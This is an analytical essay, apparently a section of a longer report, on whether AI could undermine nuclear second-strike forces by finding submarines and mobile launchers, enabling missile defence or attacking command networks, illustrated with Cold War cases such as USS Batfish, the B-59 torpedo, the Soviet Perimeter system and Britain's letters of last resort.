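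Matthew Kroenig, who wrote one of the 2017 letters, objects to any threshold because, he argues, every American president would want to save as many people as possible, so any reduction in damage is valuable. He would accept that China will have some ability to retaliate while keeping a larger American force, which he also believes gives an advantage in crises (a claim that can be tested with crisis statistics). Glaser and Fetter reply that saving lives in a ruined country has less value than saving them now, that the effort might cost hundreds of billions of dollars a decade, and that it would make war more likely. The last point matters most, because a capability that cuts the deaths in an all-out war by a fifth does no good on balance if it makes the war a quarter more likely. Nobody can measure a change that small in the chance of nuclear war, so calculating how many weapons survive can't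 resolve the disagreement.

### What a leader would risk on a calculation

Exchange models help show which inputs matter. The number of missiles in the field, the minutes of warning and the errors that warheads share can each change the estimate of surviving weapons more than a hundred extra warheads would. Some of these errors apply to both sides. Leitenberg notes that the constraints that degrade an American strike would degrade a Soviet one in exactly the same way, leaving more American weapons intact.

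These calculations are a much weaker basis for action. Suppose advisers tell a leader that a strike has a 99 percent chance of total success, and the leader sees a 10 percent chance that the model is wrong and a few missiles would survive. Then s, the chance that some missiles survive, is about 11 percent, and nearly all of it comes from doubt about the model. Improving the warheads would hardly reduce it. Nobody has ever launched hundreds of nuclear missiles at once, so no test can remove the doubt. Wirtz thought that officials would need "nerves of steel or brains of lead" to attack on assumptions like those of 2006. He roughly estimated that the attack itself would kill or injure about 25 million Russians, and that 100 one-megaton warheads in reply could kill between 25 and 66 million Americans.

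The potential victim has to interpret the same numbers differently, because it can't count on its enemy to distrust a model and may assume the worst about its own force. According to Lieber and Press, President Putin responded to talk of American primacy by promising more defence spending, and other Russian officials called for faster missile production. Podvig suspected that the Russian military and arms industry would have wanted such programmes anyway and welcomed the justification.

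## Engineering studies of finding and blocking hidden forces

Engineers directly study quantities that exchange models take as given, such as the chance that a satellite spots a missile truck or that an interceptor hits a warhead. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment have written about how AI could change them. In an interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, they named three ways to defeat a rival's second strike. A state could find and destroy all the rival's weapons, disable the command network that carries the order to fire, or intercept the missiles after launch.

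An attacker can combine the three, so it doesn't have to be perfect at any one of them. Suppose it destroys 95 of a rival's 100 missiles on the ground, and its interceptors have an 80 percent chance of stopping each of the other five. On average one missile gets through. The chance that none does is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent, so s is still 67 percent if one missile is enough. The engineering question is how much AI and better sensors could raise the attacker's success rates, and how easily the defender could lower them again.

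### Submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find, mainly because seawater is almost opaque to radar and radio waves. Sound travels much better, though only low-frequency sound goes far, and the sea distorts it. In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) explains that a quiet hunter can use passive sonar, which only listens, to find the direction of a noisier submarine. The hunter can then work out the submarine's position by moving and listening again. Active sonar, which sends out a pulse and picks up the echo, has become more important as submarines have become quieter, but the pulse reveals the hunter, and shipbuilders coat hulls with material that absorbs it. Passive detection ranges seem to be shrinking despite better signal processing, and nuclear submarines occasionally collide because neither crew can hear the other.

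AI can help pick a faint signal out of the noise, but setting any detector to miss fewer submarines also makes it raise more false alarms. Suppose a navy divides an ocean into 100,000 patches, ten of which contain a submarine. Its sensors catch 95 percent of submarines and raise a false alarm in 1 percent of empty patches. The navy gets nine or ten real contacts and about 1,000 false ones. DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) covers a Chinese study of an AI system that can reportedly detect 95 percent of submarines, and raises the possibility that the publicity is psychological warfare. Even if the figure is right, it is hard to judge the system without knowing its false-alarm rate. A navy with a 95 percent chance of finding each submarine would find all ten only about 60 percent of the time, and Winter-Levy says that a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

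Sensor fusion, which combines data from different kinds of sensor, could greatly reduce false alarms. A steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and satellite radar may be able to detect faint wakes on the surface. If the navy in the example had two kinds of sensor with the same error rates, and counted only the contacts that both detected, it would find nine of the ten submarines with about ten false alarms. But this assumes that the sensors' errors are independent, and a defender can try to fool both at once. One cheap decoy is an underwater loudspeaker that plays recordings of a submarine.

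The sensors also differ widely in range. According to an article from City St George's, University of London, magnetic detectors used to work only at low altitude and short range, but new sensors and networked drones will probably make even the quietest submarines harder to hide. Laser pulses from satellites can reach a submarine within about 200 metres of the surface, but only in clear weather.

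Undersea drones could carry sensors closer to the submarines, but a navy would need a very large number of them. For example, if each drone could detect a submarine within 10 kilometres, it would cover about 314 square kilometres, so a patrol area of 30 million square kilometres would take about 95,000 drones. If quieter submarines cut the range to 5 kilometres, the navy would need about 380,000. In general, halving the detection range quadruples the number of drones needed.

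The drones would also have to report what they heard. Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution says "basic problems of physics" limit how far and how fast a drone can go and how much it can communicate at a distance. O'Connor (2026), in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*, quotes Jones as saying that the United States has no major operational programme for large undersea drones. Repeated setbacks have delayed Boeing's Orca drone by about five years. China paraded two extra-large models in September 2025, but Jones thinks outsiders can't tell whether they are operational or misdirection. A Ukrainian undersea drone hit a Russian submarine in the Black Sea in December 2025, but hitting an attack submarine in a small sea is much easier than finding missile submarines in an ocean.

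A state would need far fewer drones to wait where submarines leave port and follow them out. It could also put sensors in narrow passages, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Horowitz expects these sensors to give real-time warning of passing submarines. These methods threaten Russia and China more than the United States, whose submarines have direct access to tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. Brookes (2026) testified in March that Chinese military academics worry about the high risk that American forces will detect their submarines leaving port.

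Stefanick thinks that Russia and China can solve this problem by keeping their missile submarines close to home, in areas that they defend with aircraft, surface ships, attack submarines and mines. Sensors are easier to install and maintain in a state's own waters than in distant ones, so he expects new technology to protect missile submarines more than it threatens them. Any drone that follows a submarine into these waters can itself be followed. The United States also has few attack submarines available to hunt missile submarines. It had 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 and 50 in 2022, and would need them for many other tasks in a war. Stefanick concludes that missile submarines are likely to remain reliable second-strike forces for the next 20 years and beyond, though protecting them will tie up Russian and Chinese ships that could be used elsewhere.

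Two other studies reach similar conclusions. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar could improve detection, that the gain would be incremental, and that a threat to missile submarines was highly unlikely in the coming decades. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026), by Jones and David Victor, argues that the laws of physics keep the seas far from transparent "for now". According to Newsroom America's *Brookings Report Questions AI's Undersea Edge, Warns of German Political Shift* (2026), the report also challenges the idea that AI will link undersea sensors and weapons into "kill webs" like those on land, and argues that stealth will matter more than connectivity.

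Some forecasts are much less reassuring. Asia Times reports a prediction by an analyst named Stupples that the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s, much as the skies did with radar. It also describes Chinese articles claiming that a networked system could cut the survival of enemy submarines to 5 percent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, point out that such a system would need many layers of connected sensors and presumably a lot of data on how each target sounds. The Hoover Institution takes a middle position, expecting drones and quantum sensors to matter most in the late 2030s and 2040s if they overcome substantial development problems.

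*US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026) reports that the US Navy tested AI-powered sonar at a multinational exercise in the Pacific this summer. Sanchez expects only this application to help, so the navies seem to be starting in the right place. The evidence suggests that submarines will stay hidden for at least another decade. But Stefanick bases his conclusion partly on the assumption that sensors and data processing will improve in parallel on both sides, which might not happen in an AI race.

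### Mobile launchers

Trucks that carry missiles are easier to see than submarines, so a defender relies on moving them before an attacker can act on a sighting. The important quantity is the revisit time, which is how long the attacker waits between one look and the next. A launcher that drives at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 4 kilometres after six minutes, an area of about 50 square kilometres. After an hour the area is about 5,000 square kilometres. If one warhead can destroy an unprotected launcher anywhere within 50 square kilometres, the attacker needs one warhead in the first case and 100 in the second. (Launchers that keep to roads have fewer places to go, so the real numbers would be lower.)

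Shortening the revisit time helps less and less, because the launcher keeps moving while the attacker's missile is in flight. If the flight takes 20 minutes and the attacker cannot redirect the warhead, the launcher could be anywhere within about 560 square kilometres, even if the attacker sees it at the moment of firing. Covering that area would take 11 warheads per launcher. The defender can also drive faster, and doubling the launcher's speed quadruples the area.

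Radar satellites are the obvious tool for finding mobile missiles because they work at night and through cloud. MacDonald's 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, simulated constellations of them and modelled attacks on a large and a smaller nuclear power. Tracking mobile launchers took at least 50 satellites, depending on conditions, and the whole system would cost a few hundred billion dollars. MacDonald found that several cheap or already available countermeasures would work against it, and concluded that radar satellites were unlikely to make mobile missiles much less survivable.

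Lalwani describes some of these countermeasures from a later paper by MacDonald. A state can cover stretches of road with netting, or build decoys that look and behave like launchers. Netting interrupts the attacker's tracking, because when a launcher goes under cover and several trucks come out, the attacker has to work out which is the launcher. If it guesses correctly 90 percent of the time at each covered stretch, it has only a 35 percent chance of still following the right truck after ten. Decoys use up warheads, as empty silos do. In a crisis, the defender could also attack the satellites, though that would be very provocative.

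AI is better suited to finding mobile missile launchers than to finding submarines. Winter-Levy says the United States probably already collects more data from satellites, aircraft and intercepted signals than its analysts can digest. China displays its launchers in parades in Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures for training an AI system. Such a system could shrink the area an attacker has to search or bombard, perhaps by orders of magnitude. It could also learn to recognise decoys, although the defender could use AI to design better ones. The RAND researcher Edward Geist has argued that AI could improve deception enough to offset gains in surveillance.

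Before the latest AI systems, the United States, China and Russia were all already sharply increasing their spending on tracking mobile missiles, according to FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020). Like Cunningham and Fravel, the report predicted that better reconnaissance would lead to larger nuclear forces.

### Missile defence

A rising missile is very bright, so interceptors don't have to find anything hidden, but they have little time. A land-based missile takes under 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. The 44 ground-based American interceptors try to hit warheads as they coast through space, and they might well stop a lone missile. If each has a 55 percent chance of hitting, four fired at one warhead would all miss only 4 percent of the time. With one interceptor for each of 44 warheads, about 20 warheads would get through. Decoys make interception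 much harder, because they are cheaper than interceptors and hard to tell from warheads in space.

AI could help to distinguish decoys from warheads and to predict a missile's path, but it would have to learn from decoy data that the other side controls. Winter-Levy points out that rivals could distort their own missile tests to mislead the algorithms. He says most experts think the contest between missiles and defences strongly favours the missiles, and he recommends a paper on it by Laura Grego. Attackers can fire from unexpected directions, use more manoeuvrable missiles or strike the defences. They could also avoid missiles altogether by using weapons such as Poseidon, the nuclear torpedo. O'Connor reports that in July President Putin said work on Poseidon had reached its final stage.

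One way around the problem of decoys is to hit a missile while its engines are still burning, before it releases anything. President Trump ordered a programme to do this from orbit in January 2025, as part of the defence system now called Golden Dome. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, estimated how many satellites it would take. Their model starts from the fact that satellites circle the Earth, so most of them are in the wrong place at any moment. An interceptor can reach the missile only if it is close enough to arrive before the engines stop, and its reach is

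reach = interceptor speed × (burn time − release time)

where the release time is how long the defence takes to detect the launch and send the interceptor. If the interceptors are spread evenly around the globe, the number in orbit for every missile launched from one place is roughly the square of (Earth's diameter / reach). Stein and colleagues also adjust for the size of the launch area and the latitudes that the system has to cover. The simpler version gives these figures for interceptors that travel at 4 kilometres a second, the speed they consider most feasible.

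| Missile | Burn time | Interceptors per missile, 45-second release | Interceptors per missile, 15-second release |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea's liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 | 289 seconds | 170 | 135 |
| Russia's solid-fuelled Topol | 186 seconds | 510 | 350 |
| Possible fast-burning design | 100 seconds | 3,350 | 1,400 |

AI would help most directly by shortening the release time, since faster detection and decisions leave more time to intercept. Cutting the release time from 45 seconds to 15 would reduce the number of interceptors needed against a Topol by about a third. But this would leave almost no time for a human decision, and the system might attack a peaceful space launch by mistake. A rival could also more than cancel the gain by switching to a missile that burns for 100 seconds, which the physicist Richard Garwin thought feasible in 1990, though with a smaller payload.

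Faster interceptors would help more, since doubling their speed would cut the number needed by three-quarters. But a faster interceptor needs a much heavier rocket, so a 2003 study by the American Physical Society took 4 kilometres a second as its baseline and considered speeds much above 5 highly aspirational. By one estimate, an interceptor that could reach 9.9 kilometres a second would weigh nearly 20 tons.

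Stein and colleagues conclude that a constellation would need between several thousand and tens of thousands of interceptors, at an initial cost of tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. That would allow one shot at each missile, and allowing a second would double the cost. Satellites in such low orbits last about five years, so replacements would cost a fifth of the initial amount every year. Cheap rockets have made it practical to launch thousands of satellites, and SpaceX already has more than 10,000 Starlink satellites in orbit. The wider system would cost far more. Winter-Levy mentions a figure of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for defences that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, has called command and control its "secret sauce" but has resisted giving details, so outside estimates rest on assumptions about the design.

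### Command networks

A state whose missiles survive still has to order their launch. According to Lalwani, the American nuclear command network has more than 150 systems, including warning satellites, radars, command centres and radio links. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks are the most plausible way for AI to threaten such networks, and the hardest to assess. AI already helps find software flaws, but defenders can use it too and repair the flaws they find.

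The attacker's biggest problem is that it can't rehearse on the real network, because a test might look like the start of a war. It has to practise on a copy, and the copy's accuracy depends on how much the attacker knows about some of the most secret systems in the world. A way in that works today may also stop working. If routine updates have a 2 percent chance each week of closing it, the chance that it is still open after a year is about 35 percent. To check, the attacker has to go back in and risk discovery, which could itself cause a crisis.

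States also keep backups that don't depend on one network, including separate channels with different frequencies and software, and some equipment that isn't digital. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit, and airborne command posts are hard to track from the ground because of the Earth's curvature. The British prime minister's sealed letters and the Soviet Perimeter system are backups for use if the capital stops communicating. Because of these backups, a successful attack on the network could cause the retaliation it was meant to prevent.

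A cyberattack might still delay the launch order long enough for other attacks to succeed. The delay matters most for a state that relies on launch on warning, and much less for one with submarines at sea, because the submarines can wait for the order.

### The case that AI makes a disarming strike affordable

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that a disarming strike is far out of reach today because of cost rather than physics. An attacker has to stop the victim from launching on warning, destroy the submarines, mobile launchers and silos, intercept whatever survives, and overcome the nuclear taboo. Each is possible in principle but too expensive at the necessary scale. Pimpale thinks that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop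 and build by the mid-2030s, and that only the leader in AI would benefit from the lower costs.

The argument uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of stopping it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, missile defence is a losing strategy. If the interceptor costs $100,000, the defender can win by buying enough interceptors. The same logic applies to finding weapons. A country with better technology might launch enough radar and laser satellites to search the oceans, then use undersea drones to track the submarines the satellites find. The radar satellites could also look for mobile launchers.

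Pimpale expects most of the savings to come from automating intellectual work, with no advance in robotics. At two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of spending, and administration, legal work and sales take 21 to 22 percent. The parts of a star tracker, which measures the direction a satellite is facing, may cost only a few thousand dollars, but the device can cost over $100,000 because makers sell too few to spread the cost of design and testing. AI might also reduce the extra costs of documentation and security-cleared staff for military products.

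More accurate weapons could weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Pimpale suggests that very small warheads that land within metres of their targets might reduce a disarming strike's death toll from millions to tens of thousands, which leaders might be more willing to accept. The lower figure depends on nearly everything going right, and leaders would still have to consider the deaths if some retaliation got through.

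Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* makes a longer version of the argument and estimates that a state could be ready to strike two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead in AI. The paper assumes AI systems that can do most programming and routine office work around the clock, but not superintelligence. The assumption about programming already looks cautious in late 2026. A surprise attack in peacetime would be easiest, for the same reasons as in Lieber and Press's model of an attack on Russia. The plan relies on missile defence to intercept missiles that survive the strike, with thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit.

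By the simplified formula for orbital interceptors, a constellation of 100,000 would have about 200 within reach of Topol missiles launched from any one place, which might be plenty if a successful first strike had left few missiles to stop. If each interceptor weighed 500 kilograms, launching them all at the current commercial price of about $4,200 a kilogram would cost $210 billion, plus $42 billion a year for replacements. The United States could afford that. However, only about 30 of the interceptors would be within reach of missiles that burn for 100 seconds.

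The tenfold saving is harder to believe. If AI did all the research, design and administration at the two launch companies for free, their total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold saving would also require cutting the cost of building and launching the rockets by 68 to 80 percent. Some of that cost is white-collar work too, as Pimpale says, and components would get cheaper, but much of it is welding, materials and tests. In the missile defence example, the price of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold saving would only lower it to $1 million, the price of the missile.

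But that might be enough if the interceptors only have to stop the missiles that survive a first strike. An attacker that expects to destroy 95 percent of a rival's missiles on the ground needs interceptors for just 5 percent of them, while the rival has to pay for the whole force. So even a threefold saving could matter if the attacker can find the hidden weapons. The studies of submarines and launchers are most doubtful on that point.

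### How much time the follower has

The two camps agree about most of the technology. They disagree about how much time a state that is behind in AI would have to respond. Winter-Levy says that the critical question is whether AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. If it does, there will be a window in which a disarming strike might work. In rough terms, a window opens if

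the follower's lag in AI + the time it needs to respond > the time the leader needs to build.

Suppose the leader needs two years to build its satellites, drones and interceptors, and the follower needs one year to field countermeasures once it has equally good AI. Pimpale puts the current American lead over China at about seven months, which would leave the follower ready five months before the leader. If the lead grew to two years, the leader would have its systems a year before the follower had countermeasures. Pimpale thinks the lead could grow, because better AI speeds up AI research and because states might stop the leaks of secrets that now occur between laboratories. The leader could also answer each countermeasure faster than the follower could invent the next one.

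But the follower may not need AI as good as the leader's. Netting, decoys, faster trucks and extra warheads are old technology, and the follower can start on them as soon as it sees a reason to. The timing depends on what the leader is doing.

| What the leader improves | Would the follower notice? | What the follower could do without advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of intelligence it already collects | Probably not | Move launchers more often, build decoys, cut radio traffic |
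| Radar satellites | Yes, as they launch | Cover roads, threaten the satellites |
| Undersea drones | Partly | Keep submarines in defended waters, play false sounds |
| Interceptors in orbit | Yes, over several years | Add missiles and decoys, shorten burn times |
| Access to command networks | Probably not | Keep separate channels and standing orders |

The most worrying cases in the table are those in which the leader builds nothing visible. Winter-Levy notes that a sudden leap in processing existing data could open a window of vulnerability before anyone else knew about it. Other states can still take the precautions in the last column without evidence of a breakthrough, but they have to guess how much to spend on them. Pimpale's plan would give far more warning because it needs large satellite and interceptor programmes.

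The side with better technology also takes time to use what it invents. Winter-Levy expects testing, changes in doctrine and political caution to make deployment lag well behind invention, especially when a mistake could mean losing cities. Pimpale acknowledges that beyond some point a project can go only as fast as people can run experiments, and Orca's five-year delay suggests that this could be a serious constraint under water. But bureaucracy can slow the follower just as badly. Winter-Levy notes that the Soviet Union was slow to make its submarines quieter, which gave the US Navy an advantage for part of the Cold War.

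Engineering can help settle some of this in advance. The relationship between a missile's burn time and the number of interceptors needed in orbit doesn't depend on who designs the interceptors, and AI won't make seawater transparent to radar. Costs are less certain, because they depend on how much of the work AI takes over. Forecasts are weakest on methods nobody has thought of yet. Geist argues that some problems may be computationally intractable even for extremely advanced AI, but Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far. Secrecy is also a problem, because the best measurements of how far away a submarine can be heard are classified.

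A follower that can't rule out a window has to plan for one. Pimpale expects threatened states to build more weapons and rely more on launch on warning before any of the leader's projects is complete, so those responses could be dangerous even if the window never opens. Winter-Levy adds that driving launchers faster to avoid detection would make accidents more likely.

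## Case histories from archives and recent wars

Engineers disagree about whether a navy could find a rival's missile submarines today, but the US Navy found and followed Soviet ones for much of the Cold War. Cases like this let historians compare a state's actual capabilities with what its opponent believed them to be, and trace how those beliefs affected what each side did. They can't show how often deterrence works, because historians tend to write about occasions when something went wrong, and a leader who considers an attack and drops the idea may leave no record. Many witnesses also had reputations to protect, which may have biased their accounts.

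### Submarines that only seemed hidden

In the late 1960s the Soviet Union began sending Yankee-class missile submarines to patrol within range of the United States. Their missiles had a short range, so the submarines had to cross lines of American microphones on the seabed to get close enough to their targets. According to a naval history published by the Federation of American Scientists, an early line had 40 microphones along 1,000 feet of cable, and computers on shore analysed the sounds. This network, called SOSUS, guided an American attack submarine to the Soviet submarine. The attack submarine then followed from behind, where the Soviet crew could hear least, sometimes for the whole patrol.

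The Americans wanted to be able to destroy these submarines before they fired, so they had to track all of them at once. If five were on patrol and an American submarine kept contact with each one 90 percent of the time, all five would be tracked at once only 59 percent of the time. But SOSUS and patrol aircraft could often find a lost submarine and direct the American submarine back to it. If they quickly found four of every five lost submarines, each of the five would be tracked 98 percent of the time, and all five at once 90 percent of the time.

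In March 1978 the USS Batfish detected a Soviet Yankee-class missile submarine in the Norwegian Sea and followed it for 50 days, through storms, fishing fleets and explosions set off by oil prospectors. The Batfish covered 10,369 miles and the Yankee 8,871, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Run Silent, Run Deep*, and as far as anyone knows the Soviet crew never noticed. Rear Admiral Sumner Shapiro, then the head of US naval intelligence, later said that the Soviet Union had counted on these submarines for a reliable second strike.

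The Americans tried to keep their advantage secret. When they followed up a SOSUS contact, they used only passive sonar so that the Soviet crew would hear nothing. They also practised on diesel trawlers, which sound much like a diesel submarine running its engines just below the surface. Their lead depended on patient engineering, and one American expert said it involved "no real magic". The Soviet Union could have copied the technology if it had known how badly it needed to.

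A spy ring led by John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer, let the Soviet Union decipher American naval communications from 1967 to 1984, according to the CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case*. The ring also helped Soviet intelligence learn how well SOSUS, the US Navy's underwater listening network, worked, according to DOSITS's *The Cold War*. Green and Long say that the Soviet Union responded as the Americans had feared, and that the United States needed years to recover some of its ability to track Soviet submarines.

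However, the ring began work at about the time of the first Yankee patrols, and very quiet Soviet submarines appeared only in the late 1970s. The spies may not have passed on the important facts until later, or the facts may have taken a long time to affect the design of new submarines. Either way, a state may be slow to fix a weakness even when it has a good source inside the enemy's navy.

Meanwhile, from 1973, the Soviet Union deployed Delta-class submarines, whose missiles could fly 3,500 to 4,500 miles. The submarines could now strike the United States from Arctic waters close to home, where the rest of the Soviet Navy could protect them, and no longer had to cross the SOSUS lines. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, also attributes the move to improvements in Western submarine hunting.

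Green and Long's two tests for revealing a secret capability are whether the state could replace it and whether the enemy would struggle to respond. Two other American decisions fit these tests. According to East German intelligence, the United States had a programme in the early 1980s called Canopy Wing to interfere with Soviet command networks. The Soviet Union could have repaired the weaknesses fairly easily, so American officials kept quiet. But in 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner and lied about it, American officials revealed that they had intercepted Soviet air defence radio. Many other methods could do the same job as the interception, and the Soviet air defence bureaucracy was likely to resist an expensive overhaul.

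Submarine tracking was at first like Canopy Wing and later more like the radio intercepts. By the 1980s Soviet intelligence knew about it, so secrecy protected it less. *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* (Ford and Rosenberg, 2005) reports that the Maritime Strategy of those years explicitly targeted Soviet missile submarines to put pressure on the Kremlin in a crisis or early in a war. In January 1986 the head of the US Navy, Admiral James Watkins, publicly promised a campaign against "all Soviet submarines, including ballistic missile submarines".

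Secrecy also has drawbacks for the side that keeps it. Holmes points out that a weapon may work less well than expected in war if its users have never practised with it in realistic conditions. Green and Long add that very few American officials know about all of their country's secret capabilities. One war-gamer called such capabilities "magic pixie dust" because players have to trust that they exist and will work.

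Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, conclude that second-strike forces, both submarines and mobile land-based missiles, have been far more vulnerable than most analysts believe. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praises the research but expects critics to object to how often it uses words like "likely" and "could have". The evidence on submarines is more convincing than the evidence on mobile missiles, because USS Batfish trailed a Soviet Yankee-class submarine for seven weeks. But the Soviet Union also had a large force of missiles in silos, so even perfect tracking would not have brought *s*, the chance that retaliation arrives, close to zero. Shapiro thinks that learning about the tracking may have helped persuade Soviet leaders to end the Cold War. That is possible, but he ran the intelligence side of the operation, and nobody has shown it.

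### The torpedo on B-59

In October 1962 the Soviet Union sent four diesel submarines towards Cuba, each with one 15-kiloton nuclear torpedo. The US Navy assumed that they had no nuclear weapons, because submarines of that type didn't normally carry them. On 27 October, American ships used practice depth charges and hand grenades to signal one of the submarines, B-59, to surface, which they considered routine. Washington had told the Soviet government about the signals, but the crew apparently never got the message.

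Historians disagree about how close B-59 came to firing its nuclear torpedo. In the best-known account, Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on board, said men were fainting from the heat and bad air, and that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, couldn't reach Moscow, lost his temper and ordered the crew to ready the torpedo. Savitsky then consulted two other officers, one of them Vasily Arkhipov, calmed down and surfaced. Arkhipov placed the danger later, when the submarine was already on the surface and American aircraft flew low over it, firing. He thought a captain could easily have mistaken this for an attack. At least one captain in the same group of submarines doubted Orlov's story altogether.

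The popular version, in which three officers had to agree to fire and Arkhipov alone refused, goes beyond what Orlov described. Historians disagree about whether a rule required all three to agree. In a 2021 paper for Air University, Major John LaMonica treats it as settled that a senior officer talked the captain out of firing. The safer conclusions are that the submarine carried the torpedo, the Americans didn't know this, and they harassed the submarine in a way that could have looked like an attack.

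During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships forced three of four Soviet submarines armed with nuclear torpedoes to surface. If each of these encounters had a 5 percent chance of ending in a nuclear torpedo launch, the chance of at least one launch was about 14 percent. Nobody knows the real figure, but the case shows that a crisis can carry a risk of nuclear use that no national leader has chosen. It doesn't settle whether brinkmanship depends on accidents or on people's decisions, because a captain would still have had to decide to fire.

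LaMonica's main point is that a torpedo the Americans didn't know about couldn't make them more careful. He finds the same problem on land. On 19 October the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended invading Cuba and called it the "lowest risk course of action". By the next day, eight Soviet medium-range missiles there were ready to launch, and American intelligence didn't know that their nuclear warheads had arrived.

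LaMonica rates several cases by how secret the weapon was and how well it deterred, and finds that very secret weapons deter badly. However, he chose the cases himself, and some have other explanations. For example, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, when Israel had never admitted to having nuclear weapons. But they were trying to recover land that Israel had taken in 1967, and they might have expected Israel to use nuclear weapons only if its survival was threatened, even if it had displayed them openly.

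### Perimeter and the letters of last resort

The Soviet high command worried that an American strike would kill the leaders before they could order retaliation. John Hines and his colleagues interviewed former Soviet officials and designers as the Cold War ended, and nearly all said they had believed the United States was preparing for a first strike, according to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. Vitalii Kataev, who worked in the Communist Party's defence department, recalled that his office treated the early 1980s as a "pre-wartime period" and kept someone on duty every night.

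Soviet planners first relied on launching their missiles before incoming warheads landed. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, described the timetable in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). Satellites would report a launch about 30 minutes before the warheads landed, but commanders would wait for radar to confirm it, with about 14 minutes left. The order to fire took 13 seconds to reach every launch site, and the missiles could be ready in a minute, so the leaders had a little over ten minutes to decide.

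The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, in case ten minutes was too little time to order retaliation. The command rockets that would broadcast its launch order stood in very strong silos. On 13 November 1984 American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart. Blair (1993) identified this as a test of Perimeter, in which the second missile apparently obeyed a signal from the first. The test suggests that the rockets worked, but witnesses contradict each other about who or what would have launched them in a war.

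General Korobushin told Hines in 1992 that sensors for light, radioactivity and blast pressure would trigger the rockets, with "no need for anyone to push a button". The system stayed off except in a crisis. Nine months later Viktor Surikov told Hines that he and his staff had designed exactly this trigger, but that the head of the General Staff had rejected it on Korobushin's advice (Hines and colleagues).

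According to Rijmenants (2010), Kataev said the Dead Hand was one of two ways to trigger the command rockets. The journalist Nicholas Thompson, who spoke at length with Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the missile forces, told KPBS (2009) that if the system found evidence of a nuclear explosion and nobody at the defence ministry answered, the power to launch would pass to a junior officer in a bunker.

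Thompson's version seems the most likely, since it fits both Surikov's claim that the leadership rejected a fully automatic trigger and the evidence that some such system existed. But all of this rests on the memories of a few people, and Surikov and Korobushin can't both be right. The person in the bunker matters because, if the sensors and radio links failed together, a machine would launch, while an officer who saw no sign of an attack might not.

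Perimeter could hardly have deterred the United States, because the Soviet Union kept it secret. When Thompson told him about the system, James Woolsey, who had run the CIA from 1993 to 1995, replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that," according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*. Blair had published his account in 1993, the year Woolsey took office.

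Perimeter's secrecy could have made an American first strike more likely. In 1980 the United States adopted Presidential Directive 59, which press reports linked to plans for striking Soviet leaders early in a war. Korobushin said that Perimeter would have made such a strike futile. Suppose that it really raised s, the chance of retaliation, to 90 percent, while American planners who hadn't heard of it thought that killing the leadership would reduce s to 50 percent. With the earlier payoffs, they would have put the critical risk, above which a frightened leader prefers to strike first, at 50 percent instead of 90.

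A secret device may still be useful to its owner, and Thompson argued that this was the point of Perimeter. A Soviet leader who doubted that anyone could retaliate later would be tempted to fire at the first alarm. Suppose that launching means a loss of 1,000 because it brings nuclear war whether or not the alarm is real. Waiting means no loss if the alarm is false, but a loss of 1,000 if it's real, plus another 300 if nobody then retaliates. If retaliation after an attack has a 10 percent chance of working, the leader should launch once the alarm seems more than 79 percent likely to be real. If Perimeter raises that chance to 80 percent, the threshold for launching rises to 94 percent. This benefit doesn't depend on the Americans knowing about Perimeter, but it has to outweigh the risk that Perimeter itself makes a mistake.

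Britain does nearly the reverse, publicising the arrangement but keeping the instructions secret. Each new prime minister writes identical letters by hand to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines, saying what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters stay in a safe on board, and officials destroy them unopened when the prime minister leaves office. The reported options include retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the decision to the commander and placing the submarine under an ally's command. A commander would first have to establish that Britain had been destroyed, reportedly by checks that include listening for BBC Radio 4.

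An enemy knows that at least one submarine is at sea with a letter on board, but it has to guess what the prime minister ordered in it. If it thinks that half of prime ministers would order retaliation, and that the submarine has a 90 percent chance of surviving, then s, its estimate of the chance of retaliation, is 45 percent. That is far more than enough to deter a calm attacker, and it doesn't change if this prime minister has secretly written "do nothing". The arrangement therefore works very well for the philosophers' leader, who needs to seem willing to retaliate but sees no reason to do it.

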